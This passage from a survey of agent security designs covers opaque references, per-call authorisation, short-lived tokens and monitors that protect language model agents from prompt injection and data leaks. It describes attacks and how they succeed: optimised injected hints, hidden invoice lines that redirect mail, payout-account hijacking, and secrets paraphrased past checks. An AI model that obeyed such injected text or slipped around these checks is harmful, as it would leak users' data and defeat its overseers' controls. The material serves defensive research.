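The two-model agent without hints fixed no bugs, as expected for a data-dependent task. With hints of up to 100 characters, Twin Agent fixed as many as the ordinary agent. The averages obscure a drop on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. Completion rose in the other three suites. The comparison with CaMeL is slightly unfair because the researchers let CaMeL retry only 3 times instead of 10 to reduce computing costs. They estimate the effect at about 4 points.

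These attacks were fixed texts written without Twin Agent in mind, so the researchers designed a stronger attack on the bug-fixing version. They used another language model to write short malicious hints and improve each one over 100 rounds of feedback. They also added a line to the bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy the hint word for word, and the agent did so every time. An attacker can therefore take full control of the Explore Agent, and the only remaining defenses are the length limit, the injection check and the Safe Agent's own resistance.

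When the Safe Agent received one of these hints and had to choose a single action, it never carried out the attacker's instruction. In tests of complete tasks, the attack succeeded in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). At least one malicious hint passed the injection check in 57 of the tasks. The researchers repeated the 11 successful cases five times each, and the attack failed all 55 times, so they attribute the successes to randomness in the model's output. Occasional success may still be enough for an attacker who can file many bug reports.

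The length limit has the same weakness as the yes/no answers because it applies to each hint and not to the whole task. Each hint can also carry much more information. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, while a string of 100 characters from the 95 printable ones on an English keyboard can carry about 657 bits, and the Explore Agent can send another before the next action. FIDES would classify any such hint as untrusted free text and block the Safe Agent's important actions from then on.

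The researchers also tried limiting hints to lengths between 50 and 200 characters. With longer hints, the agent fixed more bugs, and more of the optimised attacks succeeded. At limits of 50 and 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the ordinary agent. It offers no formal guarantee, and the researchers accept that stronger attacks might defeat it.

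## How can references keep secrets from the agent itself?

An invoice may contain a supplier's bank details, and a personnel file contains a salary. Once such a value is in a planner's context, it can turn up in an answer, a log, a message to another agent or the arguments of a later tool call. This can happen even without an attacker, because a model may include a private detail simply because it seems helpful.

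PFI and Twin Agent hide text that might mislead the planner. A data owner who wants to keep secrets needs to hide text that the planner might leak, which means hiding different documents. In its tests, PFI showed the planner the user's private files in full because no outsider had written them, but those are the files such an owner would hide first.

### A face at the door

Smart-home software had this problem before language model agents did. *FlowFence* (Fernandes, Paupore and colleagues, 2016) describes an app that looks at visitors through a camera and unlocks the front door for faces it recognises. The app also needs the internet, to tell the owner when the door opens. Once ordinary permissions let it use both the camera and the internet, nothing prevents it from sending the pictures out.

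FlowFence makes the developer split the app in two. Functions that work on sensitive data run in sandboxes, which are isolated processes that can communicate only with a trusted service. The rest of the app decides which function to run next but never handles the data. When a function finishes, the trusted service stores the result in a table and gives the outside code an opaque handle, the paper's term for an opaque reference. If the outside code passes the handle to another function, the service puts the real data into that function's sandbox. For the door, this comes to:

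```
picture = run(take_picture)
status  = run(read_door_state)
run(recognise_and_unlock, picture, status)
run(report_to_owner, status)
run(send_to_internet, picture)               -> refused
```

The table also labels each result with the sources it came from. A function that opens a handle takes on the handle's labels, and so does everything the function returns. To unlock the door or send a message, the function has to call the trusted service, which compares the labels with a list of permitted flows. The owner has allowed camera data to reach the lock, and the door's state to reach both the lock and the internet. Nobody has allowed camera data to reach the internet, so the last call fails.

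A FlowFence handle hides the data's value, type and size, and whether the function that produced it failed. If a function crashes, the outside code still gets a handle that looks like any other, and the next function to receive that handle also fails silently. If failures were visible, a malicious function could crash on purpose whenever it recognised a certain visitor, revealing to the outside code who was at the door. In the FIDES study, a planner identified an empty Slack channel from its lack of references, which it could not have done with FlowFence handles.

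The three apps that the researchers converted grew from an average of 232 lines of code to 332. Recognising a face and unlocking the door took 882 milliseconds instead of 841. Information can still leak through timing, because a function can take longer to return for some faces than for others, and the outside code can measure the delay. The researchers were considering a version that returns every handle immediately and runs the function later.

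The developer of a door app knows every step in advance, so the outside code can run without seeing the data. A language model agent works out its steps during the task and often needs to know something about the data.

### A reference with a summary

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) gives a language model agent's planner references and short summaries in place of protected values. It assumes that an attacker may control the planner completely, and may invent requests, reuse old approvals and guess references. The system therefore relies on four trusted programs outside the planner: a gateway that handles everything the planner reads, a data store that keeps the protected values, a policy engine that decides which actions to allow, and an executor that carries them out.

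Their example also involves sending an invoice to an approver. When the planner asks for the invoice, the gateway puts it in the data store and returns a reference ID, their term for an opaque reference. They write it as INV_42 for readability, but a real ID is a long random-looking string. The summary might be "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday". The planner can use the summary to decide what to do, and can put the ID in memory, messages to other agents and tool calls.

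The data store keeps several facts with each ID, and each one rules out a kind of misuse:

| Recorded with the ID | Misuse that it rules out |
|---|---|
| The user on whose behalf the agent read the object | Another user's agent finds the ID in a message and uses it |
| The session | An agent uses an ID left over from an earlier conversation |
| An expiry time | Somebody uses an ID from an old log |
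| The object's version | An approval for one version of the invoice is good for a later one |
| Permitted destinations | The executor opens the ID for a service that should not receive the object |

This differs from E's Swiss numbers, which work for anyone who has a copy. Text spreads easily through an agent system's contexts, logs and shared memory, so if IDs worked the same way, many others would soon be able to use them.

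The gateway can make an ID by computing a keyed hash of a fresh random number, the session and the object's name, without using the object's contents. A keyed hash turns data and a secret key into a short string that nobody can compute without the key. If the ID were an ordinary hash of the contents, a planner controlled by an attacker could identify a hidden salary by hashing every plausible figure and comparing the results with the ID.

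### The odds of guessing an ID

Ma and Schmid prove a limit on what the planner can learn if it receives only IDs and no summaries. It is the bound for guessing Swiss numbers with one term added. If there are *N* live IDs of *k* bits each and an attacker makes *q* guesses, the attacker's advantage is at most

*q* × *N* / 2^*k* + *ε*

The last term, *ε*, accounts for how the gateway generates the IDs. If it picks them truly at random, *ε* is zero. If it computes them with a keyed hash, *ε* measures how well someone without the key could tell them from random strings. Cryptographers consider this negligible for a good hash.

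An attacker who makes a billion guesses against 10,000 live 128-bit IDs has about a 3 × 10^−26 chance of success. This bound requires every failed guess to get the same refusal, with no reason given. If the system answered "expired" to some guesses and "unknown" to others, the attacker could learn which IDs had existed.

### What the summary gives away

An attacker who controls the planner would do better to read the summaries. The gateway produces them with fixed rules and no language model. It keeps at most eight fields or list items from each part of the data and cuts each text after 512 characters. It replaces email addresses, account numbers and web addresses with tokens, and removes certain suspicious tags and markers. The rest goes to the planner in plain text, so each summary declassifies some of the data.

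To measure the release, the researchers made 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one secret, such as two emails with different senders. If the gateway produced the same summary for both, the planner could not tell them apart. For 35 pairs (28.7%) the summaries differed. These pairs fell into five kinds:

| Where the secret was | Pairs | Pairs with different summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Text within the first 512 characters of a message | 12 | 12 |
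| List items among the first eight | 8 | 8 |
| Subject lines | 6 | 6 |
| Names of payers or payees in plain text | 6 | 6 |
| Malformed identifiers | 3 | 3 |
| Fourteen other kinds | 87 | 0 |

Each kind of secret either always leaked or never did, so the average of 28.7% depends on which pairs the researchers chose and is not the chance that a given secret leaks. A salary in the second sentence of an email always appears in the summary. An account number in the same sentence becomes a token if it is properly formatted, but may get through if it isn't.

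The formal bound for a series of reads works the same way. For each read, the researchers compare the summaries that two possible secrets would produce, and count 0 if they are identical and 1 if they differ. The attacker's advantage is at most the sum of these counts, capped at 1, plus twice the guessing bound. A single read whose summaries differ therefore raises the bound to its maximum, where it guarantees nothing. The planner still cannot use the ID to get the rest of the document, such as the text after the first 512 characters.

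The summaries also let hostile text through. The gateway removes suspicious tags, but an instruction in ordinary words near the start of an email has none, and 512 characters is several times the length of Twin Agent's hints. SecureClaw protects against injection mainly by controlling what the planner can do.

### An approval for one exact request

The planner can only propose actions that affect the outside world. Sending the invoice takes five steps:

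1. The planner proposes to send INV_42 to the approver's address.
2. The gateway adds facts for which it does not rely on the planner, such as the user's identity and the session. It writes the whole request in a fixed format and computes a keyed hash of the result.
3. The policy engine checks the request against its rules. If it allows the request, it issues an approval that contains the hash.
4. The executor receives the request and the approval. It computes the hash again and compares the two. It also checks that the approval is genuine, recent and unused, and that the user has confirmed the action if the rules require it.
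5. If every check succeeds, the executor fetches the invoice from the data store and sends it.

Suppose a hidden line causes the planner to replace the approver's address with an outside one after the third step. The new request has a different hash, so the executor rejects it. The planner can't compute a matching hash because it doesn't have the key. It also can't bypass the executor, because only the executor can call the mail service.

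The fixed format has to include every field that affects the outcome. If it left out the BCC field, for example, the planner could add a recipient there without changing the hash. The researchers' proof assumes that no such field is missing and that every action goes through the executor.

After a refusal, the planner receives one of a fixed set of messages that contain no protected data, such as a suggestion to save a draft and ask the user for approval. In a test with 50 cases, these messages raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 70% to 86%. No attacks succeeded with or without them.

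The researchers also attacked the executor directly. It refused all 25 of their forged, altered or reused approvals and accepted four valid requests. In a separate payment example, they raised an approved payment from $100 to $10,000, changed the recipient, forged an approval and reused an old one. The executor blocked all four attempts, but let them through when the researchers switched off the checks.

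### Results on three benchmarks

Ma and Schmid compared SecureClaw with an undefended agent and three other defences, all using GPT-4o-mini. IPIGuard and DRIFT are meant to make the planner harder to mislead. Faramesh checks each action before it takes place but lets the planner read everything.

The researchers used AgentDojo and two other benchmarks. AgentLeak checks for private data in final answers, messages between agents and the agents' shared memory. Agent Security Bench tests whether injected instructions can make an agent take harmful actions. All figures are percentages.

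| System | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed without an attack | AgentLeak: attacked cases with a leak | Agent Security Bench: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.48 | 70.1 | 93.95 | 91.65 |
| IPIGuard | 15.26 | 65.0 | 78.63 | 99.60 |
| DRIFT | 2.38 | 59.8 | 72.18 | 87.75 |
| Faramesh | 22.89 | 60.8 | 93.95 | 0.00 |
| SecureClaw | 0.64 | 60.8 | 3.23 | 0.00 |

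On AgentDojo, 4 of 629 attacks against SecureClaw succeeded. On AgentLeak, 16 of 496 attacked cases leaked, and on Agent Security Bench, none of 2,000 attacks succeeded. Without attacks, SecureClaw completed fewer tasks than the undefended agent, 59 of 97 compared with 68.

The undefended agent leaked private data mostly where a user would not look. The data appeared in its messages to other agents in 93% of cases, in shared memory in 52% and in the final answer in 33%. With SecureClaw, there were 16 leaks, of which 15 were in final answers, one was in messages to other agents and none were in shared memory.

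GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so the researchers repeated Agent Security Bench with four other models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Qwen3.7-Plus. With SecureClaw, none of the 2,000 attacks succeeded on any of them, and the agents completed between 84% and 94% of the tasks. Without it, 65% of the attacks succeeded on GPT-5.6-Luna and 85% on Qwen3.7-Plus, so the newer models were not immune on their own. The researchers repeated only 50 of the AgentLeak cases, using Claude Sonnet 4, and found no leaks in the three places.

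They also ran CaMeL on AgentDojo through their own adapter. No attacks succeeded against it, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks that contained no attacks, about half as many as SecureClaw. Much of the difference is probably because planners that see summaries can adapt to what they find. The adapter may also have lowered CaMeL's score.

The test setup may have raised the task scores. Benchmarks often look for an exact text in the answer, so a trusted program replaced IDs with the real values before AgentDojo's scoring. In separate runs, leaving out all such replacements, in tool calls as well as answers, reduced the number of tasks completed under attack from 331 to 282 of 629. On AgentLeak, the test software automatically confirmed the release of final answers in place of a user. The researchers did not measure how much this affected SecureClaw's 77% completion rate on harmless AgentLeak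 cases. The replacements do not affect the leak counts, which come from the agents' raw output.

### Hiding data and checking actions

SecureClaw's references and its checks on actions solve different problems. The SecureClaw paper shows this with a small test that switches each off separately and runs 24 attacked AgentLeak cases on each version. The table gives the number of cases that leaked.

| Version | Messages between agents | Shared memory |
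|---|---|---|
| References and checked actions | 0 | 0 |
| References only | 0 | 0 |
| Checked actions only | 5 | 2 |
| Neither | 6 | 1 |

The sample is too small to give reliable rates. If five leaks were spread at random over the two versions' 48 cases, all five would fall in the same version about one time in twenty. The full benchmark gives better evidence. An agent defended by Faramesh, which checks actions but hides nothing, leaked exactly as often as the undefended agent in all three places, even though Faramesh stopped every attack on Agent Security Bench. A check on outgoing email, for example, comes too late if the planner has already copied a salary into a message to another agent.

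References alone would not have stopped any of the four fraudulent payments, because a planner can order a transfer to the wrong account without knowing any secret.

All four attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo used actions that the policy allowed. In three of them the attacker chose the person the action concerned, and in the fourth the planner applied the action to the wrong object. The executor carried out exactly what the policy engine had approved, but the rules were too coarse because they allowed a type of action without restricting which people or objects it could involve.

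### Fields that nobody marked

The gateway protects a value only if somebody, or some program, has marked it as sensitive. The researchers tested what happens when marks are missing by removing them at random from AgentLeak's data. They then counted the attacked cases in which a protected value appeared in an answer, a message or shared memory:

| Share of protected fields left unmarked | Attacked cases with a leak |
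|---|---|
| 1% | 18 of 496 (3.6%) |
| 5% | 44 of 496 (8.9%) |
| 10% | 65 of 496 (13.1%) |
| 20% | 85 of 496 (17.1%) |

(These counts are not comparable with the 16 leaks in the main test, which used the benchmark's own, different measure.)

Small error rates matter because a task contains about 45 protected fields on average. A program with a 1% chance of missing each field catches all 45 only 64% of the time. The researchers also tried a detector that uses the names and types of fields, the kind of application and the privacy instructions, but not the fields' values. It found 99.2% of the protected fields, but in 117 of the 996 tasks it missed at least one.

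Marking too many fields did far less harm. With up to 20% of the harmless fields also marked, nothing leaked, and the agent still completed about 82% of the tasks. A cautious rule that marked fields based only on the data's format also produced no leaks, and the agent completed 86%. This suggests hiding a field whenever there is doubt, at least for tasks like those in AgentLeak.

The trusted programs are also attractive targets, because anyone who takes over the gateway or the data store can read the protected values, and anyone who takes over the executor can carry out any action it can perform. The checks add little delay. A policy check took about 15 milliseconds on the researchers' computer, while a model typically takes between half a second and two seconds to respond.

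### Keys that the agent never holds

Passwords and API keys are the easiest secrets to hide. (An API key is a string that a program sends with a request to show that it may use a service.) An agent's plan never depends on the characters in either, so the agent doesn't need a summary of them.

A common arrangement puts the keys in a proxy, a separate program that forwards the agent's requests. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security architecture for healthcare agents that includes such a proxy next to each agent. An audit of the agents had found keys in start-up scripts, workspace files and configuration files that every user of the machine could read. The agent now sends its requests to a local address, and the proxy adds the key, forwards the request to the outside service and returns the response. An attacker who takes over the agent can't copy the key and use it elsewhere, but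 can still send requests through the proxy. The proxy therefore also limits their number, size and destinations.

Cloudflare, a company that runs websites and programs for its customers, gives agents objects instead of a proxy address. Varda and Pai's *Code Mode* describes agents that write small programs to call their tools. Each program runs in a sandbox with no internet access and receives an object called a binding for each service it may use. When the program calls one of the binding's functions, the call goes to a supervisor outside the sandbox. The supervisor holds the access tokens and adds the right one to the request.

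A binding is very close to a capability in the older sense, since it names the service and gives the right to use it. Varda and Pai prefer bindings to a filter on network traffic because a binding provides a definite list of functions. A filter has to distinguish the requests a service needs from the rest, and the model has to predict which ones the filter will block. Varda and Pai also write that the AI "cannot possibly write code that leaks any keys". This applies only to the keys, because a binding for a mail server still returns the mail, and anything the program prints goes back into the model's context.

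In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a product of this kind from their own company, Corvic. The agent chooses a connector, which is a stored record of a service and its key, and Corvic's software adds the key to requests for that service. The researchers ran code in the agent's sandbox and made 16 checks, each with a result they had predicted.

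The code called GitHub without supplying a key, and GitHub treated it as a logged-in user. The code then searched its own environment variables and a dozen files where programs often keep credentials, and found none. It also sent requests to three echo services, websites that return whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained the key. When it called OpenAI's interface, for which it had no connector, OpenAI rejected the request for lack of credentials. All 16 checks came out as predicted. The vendor's test was small and did not cover redirects, where a permitted site sends a request on to another site.

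One connector, for an economic data service, did not work because its settings put the key in a request header and the service required it in the web address. The failed call did not leak the key.

Kenney and colleagues also used their own judgement to score eight threats from 1 to 25, before and after adding the vault. The danger of an agent finding a key in its environment fell from 20 to 4. The danger of a connector with too many rights fell only from 20 to 15. Hiding keys does not solve the confused deputy problem, because an agent can still use a key it cannot see to delete a company's files if the key allows it.

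Sometimes a user has to supply a password that no connector handles. *IACT* (2025), a white paper on the agent platform kragent.ai, suggests that the agent build a small temporary web app to collect it. The user types the password into the app, which keeps it in memory only until the task is finished, so the password never enters the model's context. But because the agent writes the app, an agent under an attacker's influence could write one that sends the password somewhere else.

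### Placeholders for personal data

Names, addresses and phone numbers are harder to hide than keys, because they appear throughout ordinary data and sometimes matter to the task. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes using placeholders to hide them. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, and an MCP client is the program on the agent's side of the connection.

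In Anthropic's example, an agent copies customers' contact details from a spreadsheet to Salesforce, a customer-records program, by writing code that updates one record for each row. If the code prints the rows, the model sees [EMAIL_1], [PHONE_1] and [NAME_1] in place of the first customer's details. The client keeps a table of the real values and puts them back when the data goes to the next tool, so the real details reach Salesforce without passing through the model. Anthropic presents this as something developers can build and reports no measurements of it.

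Tool results need the same treatment as the original data. A mail tool may confirm a message by repeating the recipient's address, which would expose the address to the model. The small open-source library *mcp pvp* replaces personal data in each result with new tokens before returning it. These tokens expire after a set time and work only in the session that created them.

A placeholder that is merely easy to copy is of little use to a model that has to reason about the data. Attic Security's *Why LLMs Hate Fake Data* describes an assistant the firm built to investigate security alerts for its clients. The logs contain usernames, internet addresses and the names of clients' computers, which the firm did not want to send unfiltered to a model in the cloud. Simple pattern-based replacement broke the model's reasoning, and the firm solved the problem with pseudonyms that preserve the context.

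An investigator may need to see that two log entries involve the same account. A pseudonym that stays the same across entries shows this, but it also lets the model connect everything that one person did, and a detailed enough record of somebody's movements may identify them without a name. SecureClaw instead creates new tokens for its summaries on each read, so a token does not reveal whether the same address appeared in an earlier message.

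## What stops an agent from misusing a reference that it holds?

An assistant that holds #DATA2, a reference to an invoice it cannot open, can still send the invoice to the wrong person. The reference is genuine, the mail tool accepts it, and the resolver inserts the file whatever address the planner writes. The four attacks that got past SecureClaw on AgentDojo were of this kind.

Permission to use the mail tool covers every message the tool could send, but the employee's task needs permission for only one operation (sending) on one object (this invoice), with one recipient (the approver), on behalf of one user (the employee who asked). A system that grants only the broader permission has to rely on the planner to stay within those limits.

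### Frameworks that check the tool but not the call

According to *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), many agents run on systems of that sort. The paper calls the two kinds of permission capability gating and per-call authorization. (A "capability" here is only a tool's presence on the agent's menu, not an unforgeable reference.) Mellafe Zuvic read specific public versions of the source code of three products: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which are libraries for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He examined whether each product, by default, checks the values in a tool call before the tool runs.

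He found no such check in any of them. LangChain looks up the tool's name in a table, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool. LlamaIndex also looks up the name and then passes on the model's arguments. The Stripe toolkit lets a developer list the permitted actions and restrict the key that the agent uses. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer or currency the model has written. A check on form would not catch an attacker's account number, because that number also has the right form.

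Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the problem by giving LangChain a fixed tool call in place of a deceived model's output. LangChain executed the call, which changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's in a simulated payment service. A companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, because the application has the authority to change the account, but someone without that authority supplies the account number.

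The audit did not cover software on Stripe's own servers, and it does not present the gaps as vulnerabilities. All three products leave these checks to the developer. How much this matters depends on the model. In a separate benchmark by the same author, 12 cheaper models attempted the attacker's action in 60% of cases on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models.

His remedy, ScopeGate, is an ordinary program between the model and the tools. It puts each call through these checks:

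1. The tool must be on the operator's list.
2. Each restricted argument must have a value from that argument's own list, such as the merchant's one verified account.
3. An amount of money must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If the policy requires it, the call must come with an idempotency key, a unique label that keeps a repeated request from causing a second payment.

ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error. The operator writes the lists, and no entry may come from a model's output, even indirectly. Otherwise an injection could add the attacker's account to the list and then use it.

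ScopeGate refused all 48 evasions that its author had prepared, including invisible characters, look-alike letters and misspelled tool names. These tests had exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which checked only whether the amount exceeded the ceiling. The special value "not a number" passed this check because any such comparison with it is false. In another test, a language model played the attacker for 40 rounds and was told the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorised attempts.

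One person wrote the defence, the evasions and the benchmark, and the payments were simulated. ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless calls in a control test, but with so few calls, the true rate of wrong refusals could still be as high as one in four. The published algorithm checks each argument separately against its own list, so if two suppliers' accounts are both on the list, a deceived planner can pay one supplier's invoice into the other's account. ScopeGate cannot detect this error because the lists do not depend on what the user has asked for.

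### AgentCap: a short-lived token for each call

AgentCap takes more account of the task. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a policy engine that issues a signed token for a call and a gateway that lets the call through only with a valid token. Neither program uses a language model. To forward the invoice, the planner proposes a call to the mail tool and states an intent from a fixed list, such as "forward a document". The policy engine then checks seven conditions:

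| Subject | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Agent | AgentCap has not locked it out for suspicious behaviour; its trust score is high enough for this action |
| Request | The tool is in the catalogue; the policy permits the stated intent for this tool; protected arguments do not come from untrusted text alone |
| Session | The agent already holds any tokens that this action requires; the new token would not complete a forbidden combination |

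If all seven hold, the engine signs a token that names the agent, session, action, resource and intent, and sets an expiry time and a budget of calls. In a sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The gateway forwards a call only after it checks the signature, the expiry time, the remaining budget and the agent's identity, and confirms that the call matches the token's action and resource.

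The stated intent adds little protection against a deceived planner, which can state a permitted intent. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not treat the stated intent as trustworthy. The check on arguments matters more. AgentCap records which values have appeared in trusted sources, such as the user's request, and which have appeared only in untrusted ones. If the policy protects the recipient argument, AgentCap refuses an outside address that appears only in the invoice's hidden line.

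That rule concerns only where a value has appeared, so a value can pass even if it is wrong for this call. Suppose the assistant has already read a trusted contact list, and the hidden line names a colleague who has nothing to do with payments. That colleague's address has trusted support, so it passes. The token is also less specific than SecureClaw's approvals, which cover the whole request. It contains no arguments, so AgentCap must rely on its trusted wrapper to send the same arguments that the engine checked.

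An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session, which receives a new token for the same action and resource. The new token's budget and lifetime can only stay the same or shrink, and the number of further delegations it allows must fall at every step. The gateway checks the whole chain back to the original token. An agent outside the chain can't use a copied token, whereas it could use a copied Swiss number.

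The trust score starts at 0.8 by default. Each refused or suspicious call multiplies it by 0.7, so three in a row lower it to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses its permission to write after the second, and AgentCap locks it out after the third. An attacker can use this to disrupt an errand. The sample banking policy requires a score of 0.8 to send money, so one injected call can block the user's own payment, even if AgentCap refuses that call. Each normal call closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so recovering from 0.56 to 0.8 would take 79 normal calls.

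Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two benchmarks, AgentDojo (949 attacked cases) and InjecAgent (1,054 attacked cases). The results are percentages, given first for the undefended agent and then for AgentCap.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6 → 5.1 | 73.6 → 74.9 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2 → 0.0 | 75.7 → 75.0 |
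| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2 → 8.6 | 74.1 → 62.2 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0 → 0.0 | 73.0 → 65.4 |

When there were no attacks, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks by 3 to 12 percentage points. Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o changed only the wording of an answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. The rest exploited gaps in the policy, which had either left an argument unprotected or not marked the field that the attacker's value came from.

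Each figure comes from a single run. The researchers wrote the policies by hand before the runs, using the benchmark's tool descriptions and its list of user tasks. The policies contained no rules about particular attacks, but the researchers knew which tasks to expect, while someone writing a policy for an office assistant has no such list.

### PACE: authority from the user's request

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, use the request itself as the source of authority. Their system receives the user's request over a channel that outsiders cannot write to, and a deterministic program compiles it into capabilities. Each capability has six kinds of limit. For the invoice, they might be:

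| Limit | Value |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Approval of a payment |
| Resource | This invoice |
| Arguments | The recipient is the approver |
| Budget | One message |
| Expiry | The end of the errand |
| Delegation depth | None |

Nothing the planner writes later can create or widen a capability. When the planner proposes a call, PACE freezes the arguments so that they cannot change during the checks. It compares each argument with a record of every value seen so far and its source. It then uses the matches to build a graph with arrows from data sources, through earlier calls, to the effect the new call would have.

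PACE then runs two checks. The path check looks for a route from untrusted or secret data to an effect that the operator has classed as unsafe. If it finds one, PACE cuts the route in the least disruptive way, usually by blocking the call. The effect check lists everything the call would do and tests each effect against nine conditions, including that a capability covers the effect and has budget left. PACE then carries out or blocks the call and adds the outcome to the graph.

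The path check detects a secret that has been re-encoded in certain standard ways, but not one that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces.

The checks can disagree about an errand as simple as forwarding the invoice. The invoice is untrusted, so if the operator classes outgoing mail as unsafe, the path check blocks the call because it would carry untrusted data to an unsafe effect. The effect check approves the same call because the user asked for exactly that. Li and colleagues therefore describe two versions of the system. The certified version, PACE-C, keeps the call blocked, while PACE-P can restore it if the effect check has approved it. Their proof that no route remains from untrusted data to an unsafe effect holds for PACE-C, but all their experiments used PACE-P.

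An experiment with parts of the system switched off suggests why. The model Qwen-3.8-27B was tested on 1,167 cases from several benchmarks. AgentDyn is a benchmark of tasks in changing environments. All figures are percentages.

| Version | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 66.7 |
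| Path check only | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Effect check only | 0.0 | 64.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 |
| Complete PACE-P | 0.0 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 33.3 |

The path check was so strict that it stopped most of the work along with the attacks. The effect check was almost as secure and allowed far more of the work, so most of PACE's practical value seems to come from comparing each call with the request.

Li and colleagues compared attack success rates on eight complete benchmarks with three models, in 79 combinations of model and type of attack. PACE had the lowest rate in 62 of them and tied for the lowest in 14. On AgentDojo with GPT-5.6-Luna, the success rate of the most successful type of attack fell from 100% to 8%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 74% to 72%. PACE was less effective on a reinforced version of InjecAgent with the same model, where 31% of attacks succeeded, compared with 51%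 without a defence.

On the full benchmarks, PACE never reduced task completion by more than three points, but in the table it halved completion on AgentDyn. The researchers point out that the smaller set has a different mixture of tasks. The reduction therefore depends heavily on what the agent has to do.

They also let an attacker search for better injections to achieve 30 goals outside the user's request. The attacker achieved 21 against the undefended agent and none against PACE. With 30 cases and one model, this result is still consistent with a true success rate against PACE of up to 11%.

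### Access that outlasts its purpose

AgentCap's tokens expire after a fixed time, but nobody can predict exactly how long an agent will need a file. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies coding agents that keep access after they no longer need it. The paper's system, Portico, withdraws access when a particular event marks the end of a piece of work.

His main example is an agent that has to add a timeout setting to a program. At the start it can use one source file and its test. The operator's written contract for the task says that the agent may also ask for a second source file, but never for the packaging notes. The work goes like this:

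1. The agent tries to read the packaging notes, and Portico refuses.
2. The agent asks for the second file. The contract allows this, so Portico creates handles, its word for opaque references, for reading and writing the file.
3. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
4. The tests pass, so Portico cancels the handles and removes them from the list of things the agent can use.
5. The agent tries an old handle again, and Portico refuses.

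The handles work much like a caretaker, except that a trusted event ends access. In step 4, Portico itself started the tests and received the result. Access does not end just because the planner writes that the work is complete, since an attacker could make the planner write that or prevent it from doing so.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. Both completed the same tasks. When the agent tried to reread a file after its access should have ended, Portico refused in all 10 runs, and the other version allowed it in all 10. In six further cases, a model was instructed to reuse an old handle to write a file, alter version-control data or contact an outside machine. Portico blocked all six attempts, and the other version carried them out. These results confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but do not show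 how often agents in normal use would misuse old access.

Portico's effect on task completion is easier to generalise. In 37 small coding tasks, each repeated five times, agents with broad access completed 97% of the runs, and agents using Portico completed 87%. Agents with only their initial access and no way to request more completed 21%. On real open-source projects, agents using Portico completed 31 of 42 runs, while those using a version that never withdrew access completed all 42. Some runs failed because Portico had withdrawn access too early and the contract offered no way to restore it, or because the model did not request it again.

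### The summariser that gives up Fetch

Access can also become dangerous before the work is finished. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent that loses a tool as soon as it reads something an attacker might have written. In the central example, the agent summarises an email for its user, Alice. It has two tools, Inbox for reading mail and Fetch for opening web pages. Before the agent reads any mail, a trusted planner fixes three steps: look up Alice's account number, read the email, and write the summary.

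The email contains an instruction to open a page at an attacker's address with the account number added to the end. The request alone would deliver the number to the attacker's server. A monitor decides on every tool call using a set *C* of tools that the agent currently holds, and a set *R* of tools that it loses on reading untrusted text:

- It allows a call to tool *t* only if *t* is in *C*.
- After it allows an untrusted read, it replaces *C* with *C* \ *R*, which is *C* without the members of *R*.

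For the Leaky Summariser, *R* is empty. For the Fenced Summariser, *R* = {Fetch}. If the account number is *s*, the two runs are:

| Event | Leaky: tools held afterwards | Fenced: tools held afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {Fetch, Inbox} | {Fetch, Inbox} |
| Agent looks up *s* | {Fetch, Inbox} | {Fetch, Inbox} |
| Agent reads the email | {Fetch, Inbox} | {Inbox} |
| Model tries to fetch a page with *s* in its address | {Fetch, Inbox}; the attacker receives *s* | {Inbox}; the monitor refuses |
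| Agent writes the summary | {Fetch, Inbox} | {Inbox} |

Dongol defines safety in general by comparing each agent with a reference agent, which has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted text. An agent leaks a pair of values of a secret if an attacker who sends the same messages in both cases can see a difference in what comes back. The agent is relatively secure if the reference agent can also leak every pair that the original agent leaks, though perhaps in response to a different message.

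The Leaky Summariser sends the attacker one request if the account number is 4471 and a different one if it is 4472. The reference agent's plan never uses Fetch, so the attacker sees nothing in either case, whatever an email says. The Leaky Summariser therefore fails the test. The Fenced Summariser passes because the monitor blocks the only call that could have revealed a difference.

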